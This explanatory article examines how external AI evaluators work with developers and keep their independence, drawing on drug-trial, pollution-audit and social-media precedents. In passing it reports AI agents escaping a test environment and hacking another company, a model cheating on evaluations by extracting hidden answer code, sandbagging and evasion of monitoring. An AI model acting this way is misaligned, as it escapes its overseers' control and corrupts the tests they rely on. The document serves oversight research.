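# How external evaluators of AI systems can work with developers and stay independent

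## What external evaluators do and why they need the developer

External evaluators test AI systems, and check claims about them, from outside the company that built them, known as the developer. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are among the largest developers, and evaluators include nonprofits, consultancies, academics and government institutes. Much of the public record of how evaluators and developers work together comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies whether the developers of the most advanced systems are on track to lose control of them. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports an estimate by Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide.

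An external evaluator may test what an AI system can do, such as break into a computer network or guide a beginner through making a pathogen, or how it tends to behave, such as whether it lies or takes actions nobody asked for. Developers run both kinds of test themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for adding outsiders partly because a company cannot foresee every risk of its own product, and partly because it has to judge whether it has been careful enough while racing to market. The paper defines verification as confirming one specific claim, such as how much computing power went into training, and evaluation as measuring or analysing the properties of a system or of the organisation running it. Assessment covers both, and an audit is a systematic assessment that assures other people that a claim is accurate or that a company meets a standard.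 Practitioners tend to call all of it evaluation.

### The main kinds of work

In the most familiar kind of external evaluation, an evaluator runs its own tests on a model, the trained program at the core of an AI system. METR, for example, uses a set of software tasks to estimate a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the model completes half the time. Other evaluators do adversarial testing, in which they try to get past the safeguards that stop a model from giving harmful help. OpenAI has also asked specialists to give a model their own biology scenarios and score how much it would help a novice (*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*, 2025). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, values outside tests because their methods differ from the developer's, so agreement between the two increases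 confidence in the result.

In a methodology review, the evaluator examines tests the developer ran. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers it learned in training) anyone can download, it wanted to know what a malicious user could achieve by training the model further for biological or cyber attacks. Few organisations outside the big developers have the equipment for that experiment, so OpenAI ran it and asked outsiders to criticise the method and results. It changed its procedure in response and explained why it rejected some recommendations. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that this kind of review cannot catch errors that only appear when somebody runs the test.

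A risk report is a developer's published argument about how dangerous its systems are and how well it manages the dangers. An evaluator reviewing one checks whether the evidence supports the conclusion. METR (2026) did this for a section of Anthropic's February 2026 report in which the company argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the support for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied on an internal survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and its summary counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement on other evidence, including its own tests. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might plausibly have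 already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Outsiders may also investigate after a system has done something seriously wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, had escaped a closed test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, into its headquarters for a few days, according to *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* in The Indian Express. Investigators try to establish what happened and, if the investigation goes deep enough, which part of the training produced the behaviour.

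Finally, some evaluators now work inside the company. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as the company's own risk assessors. Earlier arrangements were smaller. For example, METR's *Updates* page records that a staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities. METR published this work in March 2026.

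### What only the developer can supply

An outsider can do part of this alone, since anyone can download a model with open weights or pay to send requests to a released model through an API, the interface by which one program calls another. But most of what an evaluator would like to have is held by the company. Of the 15 model evaluations listed in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, 12 were partnerships. The three with no company involvement all concerned Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family.

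Evaluators most obviously need the developer when they want to test an unreleased model. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. An evaluator who wants to report before release needs a late checkpoint, preferably the final one, because earlier ones may be weaker or behave differently. Companies also use some models internally before releasing them, or only internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

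Evaluators also ask for versions of a model without safety training, such as a helpful-only model, which the developer has trained to answer any request, including harmful ones. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and an evaluator can't tell from a refusal whether the model could have answered. The evaluator wants to know because an attacker may find a way past the refusal. For GPT-5, OpenAI let groups working on cybersecurity and biosafety test models both with and without the safety measures.

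Evaluators may also need the developer to give them access to a model's raw reasoning. Current models usually write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer, but users of the leading closed models generally see only a summary of it. The full text can reveal behavior that isn't apparent from the answer, such as sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms when it detects a test.

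Logs record the commands an agent ran, the alerts a monitoring program raised, and how the staff on duty responded. They matter most for risks that arise before any release. After testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) warned that further training might only make models better at evading the company's monitoring. It added that no ordinary pre-release evaluation could settle this, because doing so requires deep access to internal systems. Investigators of an incident need even more. METR's proposals, as summarised by The Decoder, include complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and the ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour.

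Evaluators can easily overlook the settings that make a model perform well. A model works inside a harness, the software that gives it the task and tools and feeds back the results. The wording of the instructions, the available tools and the maximum answer length can all change the score. Trying to draw out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and the developer's engineers usually know the most about how to do it. For example, OpenAI sent METR a setup guide for its own harness along with GPT-5.6 Sol.

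Finally, evaluators need help from the staff who know how the data were made. A table of incidents or survey answers seldom shows who filled in the survey or what the monitoring did not cover, but somebody at the company knows. The miscounted answer in Anthropic's survey is a small example, because a reader with only the summary would have had trouble telling a blank from a "no".

Evaluators' access to a model varies in depth. With black-box access, an evaluator can send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, it can inspect the weights and the computation inside the model. Grey-box access falls between the two and may include the model's raw reasoning. The depth of access limits what an evaluator can find out, however good its tests are. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that an evaluator with complete control over the design of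 a test but only black-box access still cannot rigorously examine many safety properties.

Even when an evaluator runs its own tests, much can depend on the developer, as METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same harness, in one case by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (range 5 to 40) if cheating counted as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. It did not regard either number as a robust measurement. METR still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

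### Too little help and too much

An evaluator that protects its independence by refusing all advice from the developer can publish a false result. Suppose a developer has promised extra precautions for any model that can break into at least half of a set of 40 practice networks. An evaluator tests the new model, which gets into six. An engineer at the developer reads the transcripts and tells the evaluator that its test harness cuts off long answers, so the model keeps stopping halfway through an attack. The evaluator replies that it takes no advice from the company it is testing, and publishes the result of six. With the limit raised, the model gets into 22, which is enough to require the extra precautions.

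A second evaluator raises the limit and finds the 22 networks the model can break into. The developer suggests leaving out ten networks as unrealistic because nobody was defending them. The model had broken into nine of those ten. The evaluator agrees without looking into it, and the result becomes 13 out of 30, which is under half. It also accepts a new summary, in which the model "shows limited capability". Every number in the report is accurate, but the report presents the developer's view under the evaluator's name.

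The objection about undefended networks might be right, but the evaluator made the mistake of never deciding whether it was. The advice about the cut-off answers was different because anyone could check it by opening a transcript and seeing that it ended in the middle of a command. The advice also went against the developer's interest. A company that hopes for a low score on a test of dangerous abilities has little reason to mention a fault that lowers it, so an evaluator who relies on the developer to volunteer such faults may not hear about them.

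### Five things a developer may do

In that example the developer did several things that people tend to group together as "influence". A developer may supply information, correct a fact, ask for a redaction (the removal of specific confidential or dangerous material), argue for another interpretation, or decide what the report says. The first four can be compatible with independence, provided the evaluator still decides what the report says.

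Developers commonly correct evaluators' errors, as well as providing information such as the checkpoints, guides and scores that OpenAI gave METR. A week before the planned publication of its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR sent a draft to the four companies in the report, to notify them rather than to seek their approval. It made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments. Brundage and colleagues want audits to give companies a structured opportunity to correct factual errors, with protection against undue influence on the conclusions.

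Redaction puts more strain on the arrangement. METR was free to state its highest-level conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them, saying it could speed up other developers. METR kept its conclusions and said publicly how much was missing, so readers could learn what METR thought but were much less able to check it. The same evidence also shows why the developer should be able to argue for its own interpretation. Much of the evidence had several plausible readings, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to put it together. In that position, an evaluator should hear the developer's reading but is free to reject it.

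A developer can decide what an evaluator publishes through a formal right of approval, or because the evaluator habitually gives way. Companies' positions on this have been changing. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic says that evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish, while for new ones it reserves the right to comment on reports and approve them. Some arrangements are hard to classify. METR (2026) drafted the summary of its tests on Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR signed off on the final version. An outside reader cannot tell from the final text who would have prevailed in a disagreement.

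### Four senses of independence

"Independent" has at least four meanings in this field, and an evaluator can be independent in one of them and not in another.

Organisational independence concerns money, ownership and personal ties. METR takes no funding from AI companies, though it uses a lot of free model access from them. NPR reports that METR works in a shared research centre that also hosts staff of AI developers, and that some people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company staff. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, and some decline.

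An evaluator has independence of method when it controls the questions, the tests and the scoring. A methodology review gives the evaluator little of this control, because the developer has already designed and run the experiment, but the reviewer can still say that the experiment was poor. An evaluator can also help design tests without running them. Adan and colleagues describe a 2025 joint exercise of government AI safety institutes in which Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no sign in the published record that Kenya ran any of the models. In the twelve African projects and three joint exercises they studied, participants who had authority over design but lacked authority over computing power, funding and model access were never more than partly independent.

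An evaluator has independence of judgment if it reaches its own conclusions, and independence of publication if it can make them public without the developer's consent. Two METR engagements from the first half of 2026 show how the two can differ. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR reports that it changed no conclusion, takeaway or tone after OpenAI's review, and that both sides understood the review as a check for confidential material. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, no company could veto the public text, but METR's judgment came under pressure. METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected some of its decisions, including how hard it pushed back on redactions. It also says it sometimes held back an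 unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment, though it stands by the report's conclusions.

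## What other fields show about control over methods, payment and publication

METR has acknowledged that its need for good relations with AI companies affected some of its decisions, but nobody has measured how much this kind of pressure changes what evaluators report. Measuring it would require many evaluations of comparable systems, some with the developer's involvement and some without, and the field is too small to provide them. Medical researchers, by contrast, have had thousands of drug trials to compare, and economists in India ran an experiment on the auditors of polluting factories. Social media research adds one large case, in which Meta worked with outside academics on studies of its platforms while an independent observer watched.

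### Who can block the publication of a drug trial

Companies pay for most clinical drug trials and usually contract academic doctors to help carry them out. Before a trial starts, an ethics committee has to approve its protocol, which sets out how the trial will run. Many protocols also state who owns the data and who may publish the results. Anyone who obtains a protocol can therefore check whether the published article disclosed what the company and the doctors agreed.

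Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2006), in *Begraensninger i publikationsrettighederne i industriinitierede kliniske forsøg*, examined 44 company-initiated trials that Danish committees had approved in 1994 and 1995. In 22 of them the sponsor owned the data or had to approve the manuscript, and another 18 had other constraints. In 16 trials the sponsor could look at results while the trial was still running, and in 16 others it could stop the trial at any time, for any reason. None of the published articles mentioned the constraints on publication. According to the blog post *Evidence About How Commercial Firms Control the Research They "Sponsor"* (2006), the team found similar constraints in 44 protocols from 2004, and 61% of these gave the sponsor ownership of the data or a right of approval.

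The sample was small and came from a single country. *Industry attack on academics* (Gornall, 2009) reports that the team chose Danish files because it could not get access to protocols in Britain. It also reports that, after publication, a national drug industry body publicly attacked the researchers and formally accused them of scientific misconduct.

Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues (2016), in *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*, did similar work on a much larger scale, examining 647 protocols with industry involvement that six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. Of these, 456 mentioned an agreement about publication, and 393 of the 456 (86%) gave the company a right to disapprove the manuscript or at least to review it. Only 39 left the academics unconstrained, and the rest referred to separate documents.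 The team compared protocols with articles for 268 published trials, and 197 of the articles didn't mention the agreement. In 25 articles the authors suggested that they had been free to publish, but 18 of the corresponding protocols contained a restriction.

The 86% is easy to overinterpret because it combines protocols that let a company forbid publication with those that only let it comment on a draft, a far weaker power. Kasenda and colleagues had planned to count the two separately but merged them because the protocols' wording was so ambiguous.

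In *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021) distinguished a sponsor's right to review publications from the power to require changes. They used freedom of information requests to get the documents for 42 trials with industry involvement that Danish committees had approved in 2012 and 2013. The sponsor could review publications in 30 of the trials. Investigators had to comply with the sponsor's comments in 13 of those 30 and were free to ignore them in 14. The sponsor could delay publication in 21 trials. The researchers had to sign confidentiality agreements to see the documents, so they couldn't share their detailed data.

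A sponsor can also get a say over the text by making its employees co-authors. In *Collaboration between academics and industry in clinical trials*, Rasmussen, Bero and colleagues (2018) looked at 200 fully industry-funded trials in leading medical journals. Company employees were co-authors of 173. The team also surveyed the lead academic author of each trial. Of the 80 who replied, 52 reported that academics alone had the final say on the manuscript, but 40 of those 52 trials had co-authors from the funding company. Eight authors volunteered that their contract let the company comment on the manuscript but not approve it. Six of the eight had company co-authors, which Rasmussen and colleagues regard as an indirect right of approval.

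Few of the academics complained. Three reported that the company had delayed publication, and nine reported mostly minor disagreements. One described insisting on a placebo group that the sponsor didn't want and eventually getting it. These answers deserve some weight because the academics took part in the trials. But only 40% of those asked responded, and most lead authors in the sample had other financial ties to the company.

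### Whether the sponsor's control changes the results

The studies of protocols show that restrictions were common and that readers rarely heard about them, but not that the restrictions altered any results, which Kasenda and colleagues say they cannot estimate. Their counts allow a rough comparison. Of the trials in which the company could review or disapprove the manuscript, 61% were published, compared with 72% of the trials without constraints. But the second group had only 39 trials, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Most of those 39 were also sponsored by academics rather than companies, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

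Studies that sort trials by who paid for them give better evidence that sponsorship goes together with different results. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, pooled these studies in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017). The review includes 75 papers, which compare more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 in 100 independent studies found that the product worked, about 64 in 100 sponsored ones would. Lundh and colleagues graded the evidence as moderate in quality for the results and low for the conclusions.

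On the usual checks of method, the sponsored studies were no different from the others in how they assigned patients to treatments, followed them up or selectively reported outcomes, and they were better at blinding (keeping people unaware of who is getting which treatment). But their conclusions agreed with their own results less often (a ratio of 0.83, from six papers). Lundh and colleagues infer an industry bias that the standard checks miss. For example, a company might test its drug against a weak competitor in an otherwise sound trial. It might also sponsor trials of products that already look promising, which would raise the success rate without biasing the trials. Comparing studies by funding source cannot easily distinguish these explanations.

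It also can't show which of the sponsor's powers matters. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* goes a little further by comparing 409 industry-sponsored trials with one another. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials with industry money alone and in 80% of those with mixed funding. The difference between trials with and without an industry author was about the same. The figure was 93% when only industry analysts handled the data and 87% otherwise, a gap small enough to be chance. So there is no clear sign that outside analysts made a difference, but highly cited trials are a poor sample for detecting one, because successful trials probably attract more citations.

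This evidence suggests that a sponsor can influence a body of research even when every study passes inspection, probably through the choice of what to compare and the way authors describe the result. None of it isolates the effect of a publication veto.

### Changing who hires and pays the auditor

Pollution auditing provides stronger evidence about cause and effect, because researchers randomly chose which factories would face new rules. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. The formal safeguards were considerable. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000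 rupees for an audit, while doing the work properly at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. At that price, many auditors presumably skipped some of the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to change the system for about half of 473 plants over two years. They made four changes:

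| | Usual system | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | The researchers assign an auditor at random |
| Payment | The plant pays a price it negotiates | A central fund pays a fixed fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Checking | Very little | Engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of the readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, pay ranges from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on how well the auditor's readings match the repeats |

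Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the usual system. Auditors at these plants had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the repeat readings showed that 59% did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' particle readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeats. Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors were making up numbers.

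Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, though auditors still reported suspiciously many particle readings just below the limit. The plants responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. Those plants also had the most to fear from an accurate report, since the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off the electricity, for extreme violations.

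In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. Their reports depended on who had hired them and who might check their work, so the difference can't be explained just by the better terms attracting more honest auditors.

Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each change contributed, because every plant in the treatment group got all of them. They had too few plants to test the changes separately. They also thought that some would fail alone. Auditors could pocket a higher fee if nobody checked their work. If plants still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would win business even with some checking. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements.

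Reported pollution at the treated plants had been falling gradually, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began. This suggests the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers had not randomised the timing, so something else could have changed at the start of that year. They also warn that the gains might shrink over time, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors, and that other industries may respond differently.

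### Independence by permission

Meta worked with academics to study how Facebook and Instagram affected people during the 2020 US election. It didn't pay them, and by its own account it had no authority to restrict or alter the findings. Two professors, Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, led the academic side and picked 15 other researchers, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. In experiments the team published in 2023, changing what people saw in their feeds did not reduce political polarisation, and removing reshared posts reduced what people knew about politics.

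Meta's staff were, however, closely involved in deciding the research questions, methods, workflow and design. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, followed the project as its official observer and wrote a commentary in *Science* to accompany the papers. Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* quotes his conclusion that the studies were rigorous, transparent and trustworthy, but that the project is not a model for future collaborations because "it was independence by permission from Meta".

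Wagner gives the order of the papers as an example. In University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?*, he says Meta's researchers expected the experiments on people's feeds to show no big effects and pushed to finish those first. He suggests this could be read as an attempt to make the first headlines about how little harm the platform did, and so how little need there was for regulation. A company can do this without changing any results. Even if the academics had had complete control over every paper, the public would still have heard the reassuring findings first.

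Meta, by contrast, maintained that the researchers had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout", were not paid by it and did not answer to it. It said this in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), a post that announced the first papers and was not a reply to Wagner's criticisms. Wagner agrees that the researchers reached their own conclusions, and University of Wisconsin-Madison's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape political views* records that, for the most part, he found Meta had kept its promises. His objection is about the agenda and who could have said no at the beginning. The researchers could still judge independently despite Meta's role in the design, but that role is hard to reconcile with "operational" independence.

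Wagner's verdict is one informed person's reading of a single project, with nothing to compare it to. Nobody knows which questions the same academics would have asked if they could have got the data without Meta's agreement.

### What carries over to AI evaluation

Wagner's phrase describes much of AI evaluation well. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers largely decide what outsiders assess, who does it and what the public sees, because they hold the models, logs and data. An evaluator that depends on a developer for access should probably worry about the developer's influence over what gets tested at least as much as its influence over what the report says. If a developer readily gives access for a test it expects to pass but takes months to arrange one it might fail,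 the published record will look reassuring even though nobody has interfered with any conclusion.

The medical studies also give evaluators a good reason to publish the terms of an engagement. Readers of drug trials mostly couldn't tell whether the sponsor had been able to block the article, and some authors implied they had more freedom than their protocols allowed. An AI evaluator can avoid this by stating whether the developer could comment, require changes or refuse permission to publish. When company employees are co-authors, it is also unclear who decided the wording. The jointly edited summary of METR's tests on Claude Opus 5.5 raises the same doubt.

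It is much less clear that the size of the effect carries over to AI. Drug companies usually want a trial to show that the drug works, and a careless trial can easily miss a real benefit, so sponsors have their own reasons to want a well-run study. With tests for dangerous abilities, the incentive often runs the other way, because a careless test tends to produce the low score the developer hopes for. The closest medical equivalent is research on side effects, where a weak study is also likely to find nothing. Cochrane had only four papers on that question, and the estimate was too imprecise to be useful (a ratio of 1.37, with an interval from 0.64 to 2.93), so medicine offers very little evidence on the comparison that matters most for AI.

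Gujarat's reforms depended on conditions that AI evaluators mostly lack. A plant that failed to submit an audit could lose its water and electricity, so it had to accept whichever auditor it got. AI developers have usually been able to choose whether to have an outside evaluation. That is starting to change. Kalkar and colleagues note that Illinois will require large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. California's new system for licensing evaluators, however, doesn't require any developer to use one. Changing who pays an AI evaluator would help less than it did in Gujarat if the developer could still turn that evaluator away.

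The repeat measurements would be even harder to copy in AI evaluation. An engineering college could visit the same chimney, typically ten days after the auditor, and measure the same pollutants with the same equipment. A second AI evaluator repeating a test on an unreleased model needs the developer to grant the same access again, to the same checkpoint and with the same settings. Once the model is public, anyone can rerun some tests, but not those that used internal logs or a version without safety training. Developers could address this by agreeing, before anyone knows the results, that a second evaluator may repeat a random share of the tests.

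Even then, the two evaluators might disagree for honest reasons. Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant and a standard procedure for measuring it, but METR's own estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed enormously depending on how METR counted cheating. A bonus for matching another evaluator's number would make little sense while evaluators still disagree about what the number should be, and it might discourage them from trying better methods.

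AI evaluators can't adopt medicine's publication rules whole either. The main association of medical journal editors advises researchers not to sign agreements that interfere with publishing when and where they choose. Kasenda and colleagues allow some exceptions, such as a pending patent, but only for a limited time. A delay may also be enough for some AI findings, such as a flaw that the developer can fix. But an evaluator may have to permanently withhold a working method of getting a model to help make a pathogen if the model's weights are already on thousands of computers and can't be recalled. The developer often knows most about the danger, but it also has the most to gain from calling a finding dangerous. Brundage and colleagues propose that the public get a summarised or redacted report while the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator receive the full one. Someone other than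 the evaluator and the company's managers could then check whether the withheld material was dangerous or only embarrassing to the company.

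## Writing the agreement: access, approval and the right to withdraw

An evaluator and a developer normally settle their terms before testing starts. This should make fair rules easier to agree on, because neither side knows yet what the tests will find or whom the rules will favour. But the developer can walk away, leaving the evaluator with nothing to test. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms.

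A contract should protect the developer's interests, since outsiders may see a product it hasn't announced, a training method that a rival could copy, or a weakness that an attacker could use. But wording that protects these things often covers much more. A right to refuse a whole report is broader than a right to remove trade secrets from it, even if the company only intends to protect trade secrets.

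### Access, staff and time

On 16 November 2026, in a post titled *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI introduced four outside organisations that will work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In an embedded assessment, outsiders' access to internal systems, staff and documents is comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised this kind of access in September. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements because nobody forced OpenAI to sign them, but thinks they fall short of Altman's promise.

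Apollo's agreement lets OpenAI withhold information from it because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Evaluators can accept the first two grounds, since an engineer can explain why an export is impossible or why nobody may copy the model's weights. The third is much broader, because nearly everything of value inside an AI company is intellectual property. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the evaluator should get whatever it asks for unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse and shares that reason. The developer could still protect its secrets, but it would have to think about each refusal.

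OpenAI also decides which employees Apollo may speak to. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must bring OpenAI in before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet.

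A list of contacts makes sense for routine questions, because it saves the evaluator from searching for the right engineer and keeps it away from unrelated projects. The rule about employees who make contact themselves is harder to defend. An employee who approaches an evaluator unprompted may well know something that the official contacts haven't mentioned, and is less likely to come forward if management will be told. OpenAI already has a narrower protection, since Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Given that rule, OpenAI gains little legitimate protection from also controlling which employees talk to Apollo.

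Time is easier to define in a contract, but an evaluator may still get less than it agreed to. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to test the Astra model before its release. It narrowed its assessment to fit and then received four days, NPR reports. According to the guidance SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, says outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

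A developer needs to be free to set its release date, and the final checkpoint may not exist until shortly before then. But the evaluator shouldn't lose testing time because the developer delivered the model late. The contract could set the testing period in working days, starting when the evaluator has a model that works. If the developer releases the model before that period ends, the evaluator could finish its tests and publish afterwards.

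Developers have sought to restrict evaluators' other work. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that negotiators discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. An evaluator who moves between rivals could pass on secrets, even by accident. But in a field of a few dozen organisations, a ban covering an evaluator's whole organisation would leave some developers short of qualified evaluators and make each evaluator more dependent on one client. Applying the ban only to the individuals who saw the secrets would address most of the risk.

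### The approval clause OpenAI published in 2025

Outsiders rarely see these contracts. In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with the organisations that test its models before release. One excerpt lets an evaluator use its results for research and publication if the use is not commercial, if it does not disclose OpenAI's confidential information without advance written permission, and if the evaluator submits the work for "review and approval in writing prior to any publication or disclosure".

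OpenAI says it reviews and approves publications "to ensure both confidentiality and factual accuracy". Those are reasonable aims, but the clause gives it a much wider power. It lists no grounds for refusal, sets no deadline, and doesn't require OpenAI to give a reason. Suppose an evaluator writes, accurately and without revealing anything confidential, that a model's safeguards failed in 7 of 20 attempts. OpenAI could still refuse permission because the result would look bad in the week of a launch. It could also block publication by not replying, since the evaluator can't publish without written approval.

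The second condition already protects confidential information, so the third must either help OpenAI enforce the second or serve another purpose. If it is only there for enforcement, OpenAI could limit it to confidential material and lose nothing. To ensure factual accuracy, a developer only needs to be able to read the draft and point out mistakes, because an evaluator that ignores a demonstrable error harms its own reputation, and the developer can publish a correction. Courts in some places expect companies to use this kind of discretion in good faith, but to enforce this the evaluator would have to sue the company whose next model it hopes to test.

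OpenAI's definition of confidential information matters at least as much as the approval clause. It covers unreleased models, their outputs, and anything the evaluator created or discovered by using them. Developers have good reason to keep unannounced products secret, and some outputs are dangerous to publish, but the definition also covers the evaluator's own measurements. If an evaluator counts how often an unreleased model lies, that count is OpenAI's confidential information, even if it reveals nothing about how OpenAI built the model.

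Whether a model counts as unreleased depends on the date of the proposed publication, so this restriction ends for a version once it goes on sale. It remains for other versions because the definition includes "versions and snapshots". Suppose an evaluator tests a helpful-only version in March and the developer releases the ordinary version in April. The helpful-only version never goes on sale, so the evaluator's results stay confidential, even though they are the best available evidence of what an attacker could get from the product after defeating its safeguards. Results from early checkpoints and models that the company only uses internally stay confidential for the same reason.

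A second excerpt adds all of the evaluator's work product and the terms of the agreement to the list. An evaluator bound by it would need permission to tell readers about the permission requirement. This is how constraints on drug trials stayed out of the published articles. OpenAI helped readers by publishing excerpts of the terms, although it chose which ones.

The remaining excerpt seems to come from a different contract, as it uses different names for the parties. Its terms are more generous. Most information, though not trade secrets, stops being confidential after two years. Researchers can publish non-commercial work on the publicly available version without approval. They may also disclose what a law or court order requires, but they must try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. None of the excerpts covers voluntary warnings to a regulator, though the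 full contracts may. If they don't, an evaluator who discovers an urgent danger has to choose between staying silent and breaking the agreement.

It is hard to know how OpenAI has used these powers. OpenAI lists reports by METR, Apollo and the security company Irregular that were published after its review, and METR says it changed no conclusions after OpenAI reviewed its work on GPT-5.6 Sol. This is some evidence that OpenAI mostly uses the review as it says it does. But the list would not include a report that OpenAI had blocked. An approval right can also affect a report when the developer refuses nothing, because the evaluator may leave out a sentence it expects the developer to object to.

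A clause limited to OpenAI's stated purpose could give the developer, say, ten working days to review the draft. The developer may comment on anything, but it may require the evaluator to remove a passage only if the passage falls into a category listed in the contract, such as trade secrets or instructions for causing harm. It must give a reason for each removal, and it can't remove a finding because the finding is unfavourable. If it doesn't reply in time, the evaluator may publish. The contract also names somebody to settle disputes about whether a passage belongs in one of the categories, because even a well-written list is of limited use if the developer alone decides what falls under it.

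### How the terms changed in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence". But two people with knowledge of the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict control over publications as late as 5 October. By 8 October Anthropic's position towards some evaluators appeared to have changed, according to one person.

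Anthropic has kept a right of approval only over the reports of new evaluators, and it applies while they learn how its models operate and build a relationship with the company. A new evaluator is probably more likely to misread a result or reveal something by accident, but the developer could prevent both by commenting and redacting. An approval right also lets the company decide when the evaluator assessing it has become trustworthy, which gives a new evaluator that wants its approval a reason to be agreeable.

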